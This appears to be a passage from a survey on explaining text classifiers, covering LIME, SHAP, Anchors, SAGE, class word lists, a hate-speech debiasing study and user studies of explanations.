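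Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on classifiers built to use at most ten words for any one review, and it recovered over 90 per cent of those words. LIME also helped reveal a flaw in a support vector machine that could tell newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94 per cent accuracy. LIME's top words for one post included "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22 per cent of the training posts, and 99 per cent of those were about atheism. On web pages about the two subjects, the classifier's accuracy was only 57.3 per cent.

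SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain among players. Imagine adding a text's words one at a time. A word's score is the change in the classifier's output when the word arrives, averaged over every possible order of arrival. An invented classifier gives these probabilities of a positive review:

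| Words present | "not bad" | "not good" |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Only "not" | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Only the other word | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Both | 0.8 | 0.2 |

In "not bad", the word "not" lowers the probability by 0.1 if it is added first and raises it by 0.7 if it is added second, so its score is the average, 0.3. In "not good", it lowers the probability by 0.1 if added first and by 0.7 if added second, so its score is −0.4. The scores in a text always add up to the difference between the probabilities for the full text and the empty one. For "not bad" that difference is 0.3, so "bad" scores zero, even though deleting it would halve the probability.

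Lundberg and Lee prove that only Shapley values combine this property with two others. One of the two is consistency, which means that a word's score cannot fall if the classifier changes so that the word contributes more. LIME's usual settings do not guarantee this. Shapley values take a lot of computation to find exactly, because a text of 30 words has over a billion subsets, so programs use a sample of the subsets.

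### Rules instead of scores

A score for "not" in one review doesn't show where else that score applies. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) gives this as a reason to replace scores with rules. An anchor is a set of words for which the classifier gives the same label at least 95 per cent of the time when the other words are replaced with random words of the same part of speech. For one of their classifiers, "not" and "bad" together are an anchor for a positive prediction. A reader can tell that this rule doesn't apply to a text that lacks either word.

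The search prioritizes rules that apply to many texts. But when a prediction is close to the boundary between two classes, almost any change can reverse it, so the anchor may have to include nearly the whole input.

### From single texts to a class word list

LIME's own global score for a word is the square root of the sum of its absolute weights over all texts. With the scores above, "not" would look important (0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7 before the square root), but nobody could tell which class it favours because absolute values discard the sign. Adding the signed scores gives −0.1, which makes the word look as if it hardly matters. Separate lists for the two classes would correctly include "not" in both, but would not show that its effect depends on the next word.

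Frequency causes another difficulty, which Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld (2023), in *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations*, studied in detail. They used a version of Anchors that tests one word at a time, and counted how often each word was an anchor and how often it was not. The following counts are invented, with 1,000 anchor occurrences and 100,000 other occurrences in all:

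| Word | Times an anchor | Times not an anchor | Share of times an anchor | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 50 | 9,950 | 0.005 | 0.0005 |
| broke | 40 | 20 | 0.67 | 0.0798 |
| tipping | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.0020 |

Ranking words by the number of times they are anchors puts "the" first, because a very common word is often an anchor by chance. Ranking them by the share of their occurrences that are anchors puts "tipping" first because of a single occurrence. Mor and colleagues propose the combined score. With their settings, it is twice the word's share of all anchor occurrences minus its share of all other occurrences, and it puts "broke" well ahead.

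Their real lists for toy reviews that a classifier labelled as not spam follow this pattern. The list ranked by number begins "not, but, it, the, disappointment", the list ranked by share begins "narrower, tipping, expanding, mouths, stains", and the list ranked by the combined score begins "not, but, disappointment, broke, small".

Mor and colleagues then deleted the listed words from the texts and measured how far the class probability given by DeBERTa, a successor to BERT, fell. Lists ranked by share did worst. Lists ranked by number did about as well as those ranked by the combined score, despite containing words like "the". One likely reason is that deleting very common words damages almost every text. The experiment did not include a control that deleted random words that were equally common.

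The combined score also beat a baseline that uses no explanation method and ranks each word by the share of texts containing it that belong to the class. This baseline resembles the ratio lists one could compute for CANTM by counting words, so the result favours methods that test the classifier's response. But the baseline gives its highest score to any word found in only one class, however rare, so a smoothed ratio might do better.

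The poor result for shares conflicts with that of van der Linden and colleagues, who found in 2019 that averaging worked best on tasks with two classes. *Optimal Local Explainer Aggregation for Interpretable Prediction* (2020) notes that they found a different method best when there were more classes. The conflict may come from how each group tested the methods. Van der Linden and colleagues deleted the highest-ranked words that each text contained, so every text lost some words. Mor and colleagues deleted only the words on one short list, which affects few texts if the words are rare.

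The most convincing evidence that their lists contain influential words comes from adding words instead of deleting them. Mor and colleagues appended the sentence "It is just a small item" to every toy review labelled as spam, because "small" was high on the list for the other class. Accuracy fell by 60 per cent, but by only 8 per cent when "usual" replaced "small". Adding a sentence about "classic" games to the reviews that were not spam lowered accuracy by 52 per cent, while adding one about "board" games did not lower it. They wrote the sentences by hand, so these may be favourable cases, but the controls rule out the extra sentence itself as the main cause. The same test would have been useful for the name "Gates" in the vaccine posts that CANTM misclassified.

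*NormLime* (Ahern, Noack and colleagues, 2019) is another way to combine LIME's local models into explanations for each class. Participants in the user study strongly preferred these to other measures of importance, which is evidence that the explanations are plausible.

### SAGE and surrogates

SAGE avoids combining local explanations by scoring words for the whole task. It has nothing to do with the topic model of the same name that SCHOLAR builds on. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, define the predictive power of a set S of features as

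v(S) = average loss with no features − average loss with the features in S,

where the loss measures how far the classifier's output is from the correct label. A feature's SAGE score is its Shapley value for v. The result is a single list in which "superb" and "awful" may stand side by side, with no sign of which class each one favours.

SAGE calculates the loss from the correct labels, so it measures how much a word helps the classifier predict correctly. A name that often misleads the classifier could score low or even below zero, although it changes many predictions. Under the original definition, a word the classifier doesn't use can also score well if it predicts words the classifier does use. The approximation that makes SAGE practical fills in missing words independently of the others, so the scores more closely reflect how the classifier works. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*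 (2026) warns against assuming that such scores are suitable for choosing which features to keep.

The other global approach is a surrogate model, trained on the classifier's predictions instead of the true labels. If the surrogate is a logistic regression, its largest positive and negative weights give a word list for each of two classes.

### The 2024 benchmark

Cesarini and colleagues compared LIME, SHAP, SAGE, Anchors and several surrogates on 50,000 film reviews from IMDB, half of them positive. They removed stopwords and punctuation, reduced each review to a bag of words, and kept 10,000 reviews for testing. With the 10,000 most common words as the vocabulary, a linear support vector classifier had an accuracy of 0.863, compared with 0.822 for a random forest and 0.800 for gradient boosting. They chose to explain the support vector classifier, and repeated the experiment with smaller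 vocabularies.

Fidelity, the share of reviews on which surrogate and classifier agree, was as follows:

| Surrogate (2024) | 10 words | 100 words | 1,000 words | 10,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Multinomial naive Bayes | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Decision tree | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| BRCG (short rules) | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.62 | too slow |
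| Random baseline | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

The logistic regression surrogate scores nearly perfectly, as expected, because it has the same form as the support vector classifier it copies. Both add up one weight per word, so one could also have read the classifier's own weights.

The perfect score in the ten-word column must mean that the classifier itself was limited to the same ten words, since ten common words could not reproduce a classifier that uses 10,000. The score is therefore not evidence for ten-word lists. The rule-based surrogates are better evidence about short explanations. With 10,000 words available, the decision tree had 20 rules averaging 8.33 conditions, so it tested at most 167 different words. With 1,000 words, BRCG produced two rules averaging 1.5 conditions. Their fidelities of 0.76 and 0.62 suggest that an explanation using few words misses much of the classifier's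 behaviour, although a weighted list might do better than rules of the same length.

For local methods, Cesarini and colleagues measured a faithfulness correlation on 50 reviews. They altered sets of words in a review and compared the sum of the words' scores with the change in the classifier's output. A correlation of 1 means the scores predict the changes perfectly, up to scale.

| Method (2024) | 100 words | 1,000 words | 10,000 words | Seconds per explanation, 1,000 words |
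|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 1.08 |
| SHAP | −0.10 | 0.78 | out of memory | 40.18 |
| Random scores | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

LIME's 0.92 and logistic regression's 0.99 are on different scales, so they do not show that the surrogate is the better explanation. The measure is also unreliable when the vocabulary is tiny. With ten words, random scores had a correlation of −0.82, probably because a review contains so few of those words.

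SHAP needed more than 64 gigabytes of memory at 10,000 words. SAGE exceeded the one-day limit at 1,000 words, although its listed running time at 100 words was only 8.37 seconds. SAGE has no fidelity score because it makes no predictions.

These failures concern general-purpose programs that treat the classifier as a black box. For a linear classifier, Lundberg and Lee give a formula that takes one multiplication per word, if the words vary independently:

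SHAP score of word i = weight of i × (count of i in the text − average count of i).

If "dull" has a weight of −0.5 and occurs 0.1 times in an average review, one occurrence scores −0.45. Its absence scores +0.05, because a review without "dull" is slightly more likely to be positive. Whenever words are reset to their average counts, exact scores like these would add up to the change in the classifier's linear score. SHAP's correlation of 0.78 may therefore be due more to the approximation, or to how the benchmark altered the reviews, than to a weakness of Shapley values.

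A linear classifier also avoids the main difficulty of combining local scores, which is that a word's score can change sign between contexts. Each word pushes the prediction in the same direction in every review, so a single global list can be exact.

### How much word frequencies can reproduce

Naive Bayes connects this benchmark with topic models. As a surrogate, it counts words separately in the reviews that the classifier labelled positive and in those it labelled negative. If p₊(w) and p₋(w) are the shares of word w in the two groups, with a small constant added to each count to avoid zeros, naive Bayes labels a new review positive when

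log(number of positive reviews / number of negative reviews) + sum over w of (count of w) × log( p₊(w) / p₋(w) )

is above zero. These are the same frequencies per predicted class that CANTM's class-to-word decoder approaches in training. The fidelity of 0.87 therefore gives an idea of how much of a classifier such frequencies can reproduce, and it is high enough to refute the view that they contain no information about the classifier's behaviour.

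But naive Bayes uses the ratio of a word's frequencies in the two groups. A word that is equally common in both, as "film" may well be, adds nothing to the sum, although it would rank high on a list sorted by frequency. Naive Bayes also uses all 10,000 words, and its fidelity would be lower with only the top ten of each class.

An agreement of 0.87 is less impressive than the random baseline of 0.50 suggests, because two classifiers trained on the same task often agree when both are right. A second classifier with an accuracy of 0.85 and errors independent of the first one's would agree with it on 0.863 × 0.85 + 0.137 × 0.15, or 75 per cent of reviews. Real classifiers tend to misclassify the same difficult reviews, which raises agreement further. A more informative control would be naive Bayes trained on the true labels. If it also agreed with the support vector classifier 87 per cent of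 the time, learning from the predictions would have added nothing.

Agreement also does not prove that naive Bayes relies on the same words as the classifier. Naive Bayes treats every word as separate evidence, so if "waste" and "time" usually occur together, it counts both, even if the classifier responds to only one. This double counting may be why its fidelity falls from 0.90 to 0.87 when the vocabulary grows from 1,000 to 10,000 words.

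The benchmark includes no topic model, and its classifier ignores word order, so we cannot assume 0.87 holds for CANTM. BERT can treat "not bad" and "bad" differently in ways that no table of single words can reproduce. One could easily train naive Bayes on CANTM's predictions and measure the fidelity directly.

### The user study

Cesarini and colleagues also recruited 42 people through Prolific, a website for paid studies. All were fluent in English and had finished at least secondary school, and most were under 40. They took 13 minutes on average and earned about £9 an hour. The study compared LIME, Anchors, a logistic regression and a decision tree.

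In the first eight questions, participants read a review and decided whether it was positive or negative. Half of these questions came with an explanation from one of the four methods. The researchers recorded response times and treated a shorter time as a sign that the explanation was useful. In the ninth question, participants learned the label of a review and rated their satisfaction with each of the four explanations from 1 to 5. In the tenth, they chose the explanation they trusted most and gave a reason.

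| Explanation | Scope | Average satisfaction | Most trusted, of 39 valid answers | Effect on response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | global | 3.04 | 27 | generally longer |
| Decision tree | global | 2.96 | 9 | shorter |
| Anchors | a group of similar texts | 2.62 | 1 | shorter, the best of the four |
| LIME | local | 2.55 | 2 | mixed |

Cesarini and colleagues conclude that global explanations are more satisfying and trustworthy but less practical than local ones. People clearly preferred logistic regression on the trust question, where 27 of 39 chose it. The satisfaction scores are closer together, and even the best is only just above the middle of the scale.

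Participants' reasons make the result less reassuring. They liked words that made sense, and one who chose the decision tree wrote that its words were "really related to the movie". Global lists contain common, typical words, whereas local explanations may pick out odd ones that happened to matter in a single review. A topic model's list would probably also seem plausible to participants, whether or not the classifier used its words.

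The timing test is not evidence of faithfulness either. Participants judged the review rather than predicting the classifier's output, and a highlighted "superb" can speed up that judgement simply by summarising the review. Cesarini and colleagues do not report whether the answers were correct, so some of the faster ones may have been careless.

The 2018 study of Anchors came closer to testing understanding, though none of its tasks for users was text classification. Ribeiro and colleagues asked 26 students to predict a model's output on new cases and to answer "I don't know" unless they were very confident. On a task about predicting people's incomes, 54.8 per cent of the students' answers were right without explanations, 68.3 per cent after one LIME explanation and 100 per cent after one anchor. However, they answered only 43 per cent of the cases with the anchor, against 89 per cent with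 LIME. After a second explanation, the share of right answers was similar for the two methods, at 87.4 per cent for Anchors and 89.9 per cent for LIME. In a task that involved questions about an image, one LIME explanation lowered the share of right answers from 61.5 to 57.5 per cent.

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019), in *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, designed a similar test for texts. People see only the words or phrases in an explanation and guess the class. The explanation gains points if their guess matches the classifier's prediction, even when that prediction is wrong. In the IMDB study, this rule would have separated explanations of the classifier from summaries of the review.

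### Scores on transformers

Most current text classifiers are transformers like BERT, in which a word's effect depends on the words around it. Recent work on these models suggests that a single faithfulness score, such as the benchmark's 0.92, may be less trustworthy than it appears.

In the legal study by El Kacemi and colleagues, a fairness penalty worsened the sufficiency of SHAP's explanations without changing the classifier's performance. Sufficiency worsened in the same way when they retrained the classifier with the penalty's word pairs shuffled, so that the pairs no longer represented stereotypes. SHAP's faithfulness can therefore depend on details of training that do not affect accuracy. The effect is not universal, because they also cite a study of the same court by Brandl and colleagues in which a related score stayed between 77.0 and 78.8 across several fairness methods.

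The legal classifier reads only the first 256 and last 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each judgment, and about 80 per cent of judgments are longer than that. Words in the middle of these longer judgments cannot affect the prediction, so SHAP correctly ignores them, but a frequency list compiled from the full judgments would count them.

The choice of measure also matters. Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025) bring together ten measures of faithfulness in *DeepFaith* and point out that these often conflict. They trained a neural network to produce word scores directly, and it had the highest overall faithfulness on 12 tasks with images, tables and texts, including IMDB reviews. It had an advantage over older methods because part of its training rewarded the same correlation between scores and output changes that some of the ten measures use.

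Guo and colleagues prove that a single explanation would be best on all ten measures if its scores always had the highest possible correlation with the effect of removing words. The invented "not bad" classifier shows why there may be no set of word scores that achieves this perfectly. Removing "not" changes the probability by 0.7 and removing "bad" changes it by 0.4, but removing both changes it by only 0.3. Two scores cannot add up to less than either of them unless one is negative, and a negative score would contradict the effect of removing that word alone.

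Sun describes methods that score pairs of words or whole phrases instead of single words, so that "not bad" can have its own score. These methods work better for explaining single texts than for producing global lists, since a vocabulary of 10,000 words has almost 50 million possible pairs.

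## Averaged word scores from a hate-speech classifier

Researchers can also test a class word list by retraining. If the list suggests that certain words lead a classifier to make a particular mistake, they can train a second classifier to rely less on those words and see whether it makes the mistake less often. Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020) did this with a BERT hate-speech classifier in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*.

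They suspected that hate-speech classifiers react to group names such as "muslim", "gay" or "black" regardless of context. Their classifier labeled a post from the social network Gab that calls black people backward as "hate", but it gave the same label to a *New York Times* sentence about ethnic hatred among Africans. A classifier could easily learn this from forums where people mention these groups mainly to attack them.

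### Scoring words with sampling and occlusion

Kennedy and colleagues first trained a logistic regression on word frequencies in 24,353 Gab posts, 2,027 of them hateful. From the words with the largest weights towards "hate", they picked 25 that identify groups, including "muslim", "jews", "women", "white" and "mexican".

BERT has no single weight for each word, so they scored its words with sampling and occlusion (SOC), a post-hoc method from 2020. Let s(x) be the classifier's raw score for "hate" minus its raw score for "not hate". To score a word or phrase p in a text x, SOC replaces the words around p with others that a language model finds likely, and computes s with p present and with p masked. It repeats this with different surroundings and takes the average:

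φ(p) = average over sampled surroundings of ( s(x) − s(x without p) ).

Suppose that masking "muslim" in a hostile post lowers s by 3, but by only 1 on average when the neighbouring words vary. Plain occlusion, which masks the word in the original text, gives a score of 3. SOC gives 1, the part of the effect that doesn't depend on those neighbours. The SOC score is the relevant one if we suspect that the classifier ignores context.

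Kennedy and colleagues averaged each word's scores over 1,586 test posts and printed the top 20. Nearly half are slurs. Five are among the 25 identity words: "jews", "islam", "homosexuality", "mexican" and "muslim". The list also contains "nihon", "niro" and "nitrous", which the paper does not explain. All three begin with the same two letters as the slur at the top of the list. BERT splits uncommon words into pieces, so their high scores may come from a shared first piece. Some words could also have made the list because of a single post, since the paper mentions no minimum number of occurrences.

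### Penalising the scores

The researchers then trained new classifiers with a penalty on the identity words:

loss = classification loss + α × sum over identity words w in the text of φ(w)².

A larger α makes the penalty stronger. The penalty squares each score, so a score of 2 adds four times as much as a score of 1, and a negative score adds as much as a positive one of the same size. The classifier may still use a group name in combination with neighbouring words. For example, if "muslim" raised s by 2 in half of the sampled surroundings and lowered it by 2 in the other half, φ would be zero and there would be no penalty.

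For comparison, Kennedy and colleagues also tried penalizing plain occlusion scores, and tried deleting the identity words from all training and test posts. They repeated the experiment on sentences from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, using the ten identity words that also had large weights there.

To measure overreaction, they collected 12,500 *New York Times* articles containing the 25 words, divided equally among the words, and 5,000 articles containing the ten Stormfront words. They assumed that none of the articles was hateful, apart from quotations, so they counted every "hate" label as a false positive.

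| Classifier (2020, averages of ten runs) | F1 on Gab, % | News accuracy after Gab training, % | F1 on Stormfront, % | News accuracy after Stormfront training, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 67.91 | 77.79 | 55.44 | 92.29 |
| BERT, identity words deleted | 63.44 | 89.78 | 54.60 | 92.47 |
| Plain occlusion penalty, α = 0.1 | 64.14 | 89.43 | 53.82 | 95.39 |
| SOC penalty, α = 0.1 | 69.52 | 83.16 | 55.55 | 93.93 |
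| SOC penalty, α = 1 | 66.67 | 90.06 | 54.97 | 95.40 |

For classifiers trained on Gab, the stronger SOC penalty cut the share of news articles wrongly labelled as hate from 22 to 10 per cent. Deleting the group names did almost as well on the news, but it lowered F1 on Gab by 4.5 points because the classifier missed more hateful posts. Group names evidently help identify hate speech when the classifier can take their context into account. The weaker SOC penalty gave the best F1 and the stronger one the best news accuracy, so users have to choose which measure to favour.

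The stronger penalty did not help on every new source. When Kennedy and colleagues trained on Gab and tested on Stormfront, it lowered F1 from 42.84 to 39.20. When they trained on Stormfront and tested on Gab, F1 rose from 53.80 to 56.82.

None of the 25 identity words stayed in BERT's top 20. "Muslim" fell by 1,855 places and "islam" by 882. "Mosques" and "muhammad" also dropped out, although neither was among the penalised words. Kennedy and colleagues point to words that entered the top 20, such as "poisoned" and "blamed", as signs that the classifier had learned from the context of group names. But "alive", "ought" and "stayed" also entered, and they are much harder to connect with hate.

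### Why the news result matters more than the list

The lower rank of "muslim" is weak evidence, because training pushed its score towards zero. The news articles are an independent check, because the penalty did not use them. If the classifier had been reacting to something else in the articles, such as political vocabulary, suppressing the group names would have left most of the false positives in place.

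With the stronger penalty, the classifier must have labelled more Gab posts as hate, even as it labelled fewer news articles that way, because it found 69.4 per cent of the hateful posts, up from 66.8, while the share of its "hate" labels that were right fell from 69.9 to 64.3 per cent. This counts against the simpler explanation that the penalty made the classifier reluctant to call anything hateful.

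The experiment supports a claim only about the group names on the list. The penalised words came from the logistic regression, and BERT's averaged list was used only to confirm that BERT had a similar tendency. Nobody tested "nihon" or "nitrous". A control that penalised 25 other common words would have shown whether the improvement depended on choosing group names.

The CANTM preprint suggested that class-associated topics could reveal a classifier's biases, but neither version of the paper includes a test like this one. Such a test would need to penalize the classifier's response to a suspect word rather than the word's weight in the decoder.

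Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick (2021), in *Reproducibility Report*, repeated the experiment with the original code and got mixed results. On Gab, the weaker SOC penalty raised news accuracy from 70.48 to 74.56 per cent, a gain smaller than the variation between runs, while the plain occlusion penalty raised it to 90.23. On Stormfront, news accuracy with the stronger SOC penalty was 90.86 per cent, slightly below ordinary BERT's 91.87. The evidence for a real effect is therefore better for Gab than for Stormfront.

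### What an average leaves out

Someone has to choose the identity words, and the penalty does not directly protect groups whose names are left out, such as "immigrants" and "refugees", which are not among the 25. The averaged scores don't reliably show which words are missing, because a word's effect varies with context and averaging removes that variation.

An average can also miss a biased word. *Independent Ethical Assessment of Text Classification Models* (Singh, Chen and colleagues, 2021) audited a hate-speech classifier at the consulting firm PwC. The global SHAP list was mostly profanity. But on harmless sentences written to differ only in the religion named, the classifier gave the Muslim versions an average probability of hate of 15.6 per cent, against 11.2 per cent for the Christian ones. "Muslim" occurred in only about six of the 34,220 training tweets, so it had little chance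 of ranking high in any summary of similar tweets.

In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) found a similar gap in a large collection of online comments. The ten words most strongly associated with the labels were all insults. In their method, a language model proposes patterns in the texts. The researchers keep those associated with a label, then edit them out to see whether the classifier's probabilities change. Six of the ten patterns they found contained identity words, and the classifier relied on all ten when the researchers removed patterns that occurred together. Retraining BERT's last layer on comments balanced for these patterns raised the lowest accuracy for any group from 59 to 72 per cent. With a different retraining method, however, the list of insults gave better results than the patterns.

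On film reviews, Ravuru and Srivastava found many words associated with a label but, by their test, none that the classifier relied on. The classifier may still have used words of praise and blame, because the edits had to preserve a review's meaning and so could replace one negative expression with another without changing the prediction.

### Can a classifier hide its bias from the explanation?

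Another risk of training against an explanation is that the classifier may learn to produce harmless-looking scores while its predictions stay biased. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, checked this with 16 variants of post-hoc methods. They measured bias by replacing the group words in a text with those of another group and recording how much the predicted probability changed. They then tested whether the predictions with high scores on group words also changed the most.

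Occlusion and some gradient methods identified biased predictions well, and mostly still did after training with penalties on word scores. Attention did much worse after such training, especially when the penalty was on attention itself. An auditor should therefore use a different method from the one used in training, preferably one based on occlusion.

Wang and colleagues also found that penalties on word scores reduced several kinds of bias, usually with little loss of accuracy. But the scores were unreliable for choosing the fairest of several classifiers. Swapping the group words in a validation set and measuring the change worked better, and often took less computation than the explanations.

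A different type of penalty encourages the classifier to give higher scores to words that people have marked as evidence. *ER-Test* (Joshi, Chan and colleagues, 2022) found that this can improve performance on unfamiliar data even when people have marked only a few texts. *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (2024) reports that the penalty can conflict with classifying correctly. In *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection* (Qureshi, Khan and colleagues, 2026), F1 on English posts rose only from 0.82 to at most 0.84. Qureshi and colleagues also ran a word-removal test but give no result for the classifier trained without a penalty, so it is unclear whether the penalty made the explanations more faithful.

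The original suspicion applies less well to some newer classifiers. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, tested four large language models on 421 sentence templates, changing only the group named. Differences in false positives between groups largely disappeared. But one model missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups, and another 4.4 points more often. Lists of the words that push hardest towards "hate" are badly suited to finding this error, because it comes from a word the model reacts to too weakly.

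### How researchers read word scores in 2026

Many researchers still read the scores without testing them. Zia and Malik (2026), in *An Explainable DistilBERT–BiLSTM–Attention Framework for Binary and Multi-Class Hate Speech Detection*, show LIME scores for three posts. Insults score high and words such as "is" score low. They conclude that their classifiers "effectively distinguish harmful intent from general context". But they did not remove the words or swap group names, and the insults could have raised the classifiers' output in any context.

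In one of Zia and Malik's examples, LIME ranks "yall" among the most influential words in a post labelled as hate. They describe the word as offensive, but it is a contraction of "you all" that is common in Southern and African American English. Wang and Song cite earlier findings that hate-speech classifiers flag African American English too often, so the word's score may reflect a bias against a dialect. Replacing "yall" with "you" in a few hundred posts would be an easy way to check for this.

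Nipu, Mitra and colleagues (2026) are more careful in *Ben-Misandry*. They trained a classifier to detect hatred of men in Bengali comments. In one comment, SHAP gave the highest score to the word for "custody", which was also the most distinctive word of that comment's class in the dataset. But a language model had written all 5,000 comments, and Nipu and colleagues warn that it may have used "custody" in that class far more than real people would. That SHAP and the word counts agree may therefore show only that the classifier had learned the language model's word patterns.

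## What people can do with class word lists

A class word list might help someone understand what the texts in a class are about, guess the correct label of a new text, or predict the label the classifier will give it. To test the list as an explanation of the classifier, a study must have people predict or manipulate the classifier's output. Cesarini and colleagues instead asked people to judge film reviews, and HINT's raters scored explanations of single texts.

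### Fooling a detector of fake reviews

Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) tested something very close to a class word list in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, using classifiers that separate genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. People are only about 60 per cent accurate at this task, while a logistic regression on single words reached 87.8 per cent and a BERT classifier 89.8. Participants therefore could not predict the classifiers' outputs well just by working out the correct label, and they had few preconceptions about which words would matter.

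Each of the 173 participants worked through 20 training reviews and ten test reviews, with one test review after every two training reviews. For each review, they guessed the classifier's label, then saw the label it had given and its confidence. They then had three minutes to edit the review to lower that confidence, if possible enough to flip the label. The screen showed the new confidence after each edit. Edits could not change the guest's experience, so participants could change "My husband and I" to "We" but could not add a complaint about the staff. Most groups saw an explanation while editing the training reviews, but no group saw one during the test reviews, so the test reviews measured what participants had learned.

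Each classifier had a control group that never saw an explanation. For the logistic regression, the explanation highlighted words according to the classifier's own weights. For BERT, one group saw highlights from LIME and another from integrated gradients, a post-hoc method that adds up gradients along a path from a neutral input to the actual text. Two more groups saw highlights from a surrogate, a linear model that Arora and colleagues trained to copy BERT's labels on 13,700 further hotel reviews. The surrogate matched 88.2 per cent of those labels. One of these two groups also saw "global cue words", which are class word lists containing the 20 words with the largest surrogate weights for each class.

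| Classifier and explanation (2021) | Correct guesses, % | Labels flipped in training, % | Labels flipped in test, % | Fall in confidence in training, points | Fall in confidence in test, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, none | 53.1 | 8.2 | 15.0 | 8.0 | 5.9 |
| Logistic regression, own weights | 54.5 | 36.7 | 16.0 | 21.3 | 8.9 |
| BERT, none | 57.1 | 15.0 | 12.4 | 10.7 | 9.2 |
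| BERT, LIME | 56.4 | 14.4 | 7.7 | 10.2 | 6.1 |
| BERT, integrated gradients | 56.6 | 23.6 | 13.6 | 16.5 | 10.4 |
| BERT, surrogate's weights | 60.5 | 32.2 | 21.3 | 22.6 | 14.9 |
| BERT, surrogate's weights and word lists | 55.7 | 40.6 | 31.6 | 29.9 | 23.6 |

Participants always guessed before the explanation appeared, so the study measured only guesses made without an explanation in view. None of the explanations significantly improved the guesses, and the group with the word lists did slightly worse than the control group.

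When editing reviews in the test, people who had seen the word lists flipped 31.6 per cent of BERT's labels, against 12.4 per cent for the control group. For 25 people with ten test reviews each, that is about 79 flipped labels instead of 31. The surrogate's highlights alone also seemed to help, but their advantage in the test was not significant at the 5 per cent level. People in the LIME group did no better than the control group, even while they could see the highlights. For the logistic regression, the weights helped a great deal while people could see them, but the advantage in flipped labels had almost disappeared by the test.

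This is good evidence that a short word list for each class can teach people something about a BERT classifier. It is less clear how much the lists would help on their own, because participants always saw them with highlights. The words were also ranked by their weights in a model fitted to BERT's predictions, whereas CANTM's lists mostly follow word frequency. One could repeat the experiment with the most frequent words in each predicted class. Those lists would probably help less, since words like "hotel" and "room" are presumably common in both genuine and fake reviews.

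### Why editing was easier than guessing

Knowing a few influential words can be enough to flip a label, because an editor can insert them into almost any review, but guessing a label requires weighing all the words already there. Suppose the listed words in a review add 1.0 to the score for "genuine", while 80 unlisted words each add 0.02 to the score for "fake". The classifier predicts "fake", by 1.6 to 1.0, but someone who knows only the lists would guess "genuine". That person could still flip the label by inserting two more listed words worth 0.5 each. Arora and colleagues give a similar explanation: people may learn a few associations without understanding how the classifier combines them.

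Editors could also try repeatedly, making 7.5 edits per review on average and seeing the result each time, whereas they had only one guess. The lists still influenced what they tried. In the test reviews, where the lists were no longer on screen, 18.2 per cent of insertions and 17.3 per cent of deletions involved a listed word.

People's attention to an explanation is a poor sign of its value. When people saw LIME's highlights, 67 per cent of first substitutions changed a word in the most strongly highlighted fifth of the review, compared with 47 per cent when they saw the surrogate's highlights. Yet edits to the words LIME highlighted contributed less to the fall in the classifier's confidence.

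Other studies have also found it hard to improve people's predictions. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested five explanation methods on two tasks. In forward simulation, people predict the classifier's output for a new input. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input, the classifier's output and an explanation, and then predict the output for an altered version of the input. On texts, no method clearly improved people's predictions in both tasks. Participants gave one method some of the highest ratings for quality, but it did not clearly help them predict the classifier's output.

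A study of image classification suggests that global explanations may need to be paired with local ones. In *Best of both worlds* (2021), participants predicted whether a classifier would label an image "zebra". They were right 69 per cent of the time without explanations and 65 per cent with a global explanation based on visual concepts. When they also had a local explanation for each image, accuracy rose to 82 per cent. This may be partly because an explanation computed for a specific image can reveal the answer for that image. Arora and colleagues removed explanations from their test reviews for that reason.

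Researchers can save money by having a language model predict the classifier's outputs instead of people, but the language model may be able to do this without the explanation. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) reports that concept-based explanations barely improved such predictions when the class names were visible, and investigates whether the language models relied mainly on prior knowledge of the task. A test of class word lists would face the same problem, since a language model can guess what a "vaccines" classifier does from the name alone.

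Hiding the class names would make the lists more useful, but possibly for the wrong reason. A list of typical words reveals the subject of an unnamed class even if the classifier uses none of those words.

### Sorting documents

Most user studies of topic models measure how well people understand documents. In *Scalable and interpretable data representation for high-dimensional, complex data*, Kim, Patel and colleagues (2015) wanted to help people find out why a classifier had mislabelled a text, but their experiment involved no classifier predictions. They showed 24 engineers sets of 2, 8, 16 or 32 newsgroup posts and asked whether all the posts in a set belonged to the same category (sports, politics, medicine or computers).

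The engineers saw the posts in four forms. The first was the raw text. The second was the ten words with the highest tf-idf weight in each post, which are words that are common in the post but rare elsewhere. The third showed each post's shares of four LDA topics, with the top ten words of each topic. The fourth showed each post's positive or negative weights on four components from principal component analysis (PCA), a standard way to compress data. The LDA and PCA forms came as both bar charts and tables.

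LDA's main benefit was speed. With the bar charts, the engineers answered on average 4.5 times as fast as with raw text and three times as fast as with tf-idf words. With the tables, they answered 2.8 times as fast as with raw text and twice as fast as with tf-idf words. Accuracy with LDA was similar to accuracy with raw text and somewhat higher than with tf-idf words, but neither difference was significant. LDA was significantly more accurate than PCA for sets of 32 posts. In table form, it was also significantly more accurate than PCA for sets of 16. Each engineer answered one question for each form and set size, so every accuracy figure is based on only 24 answers. The experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference between LDA and raw text.

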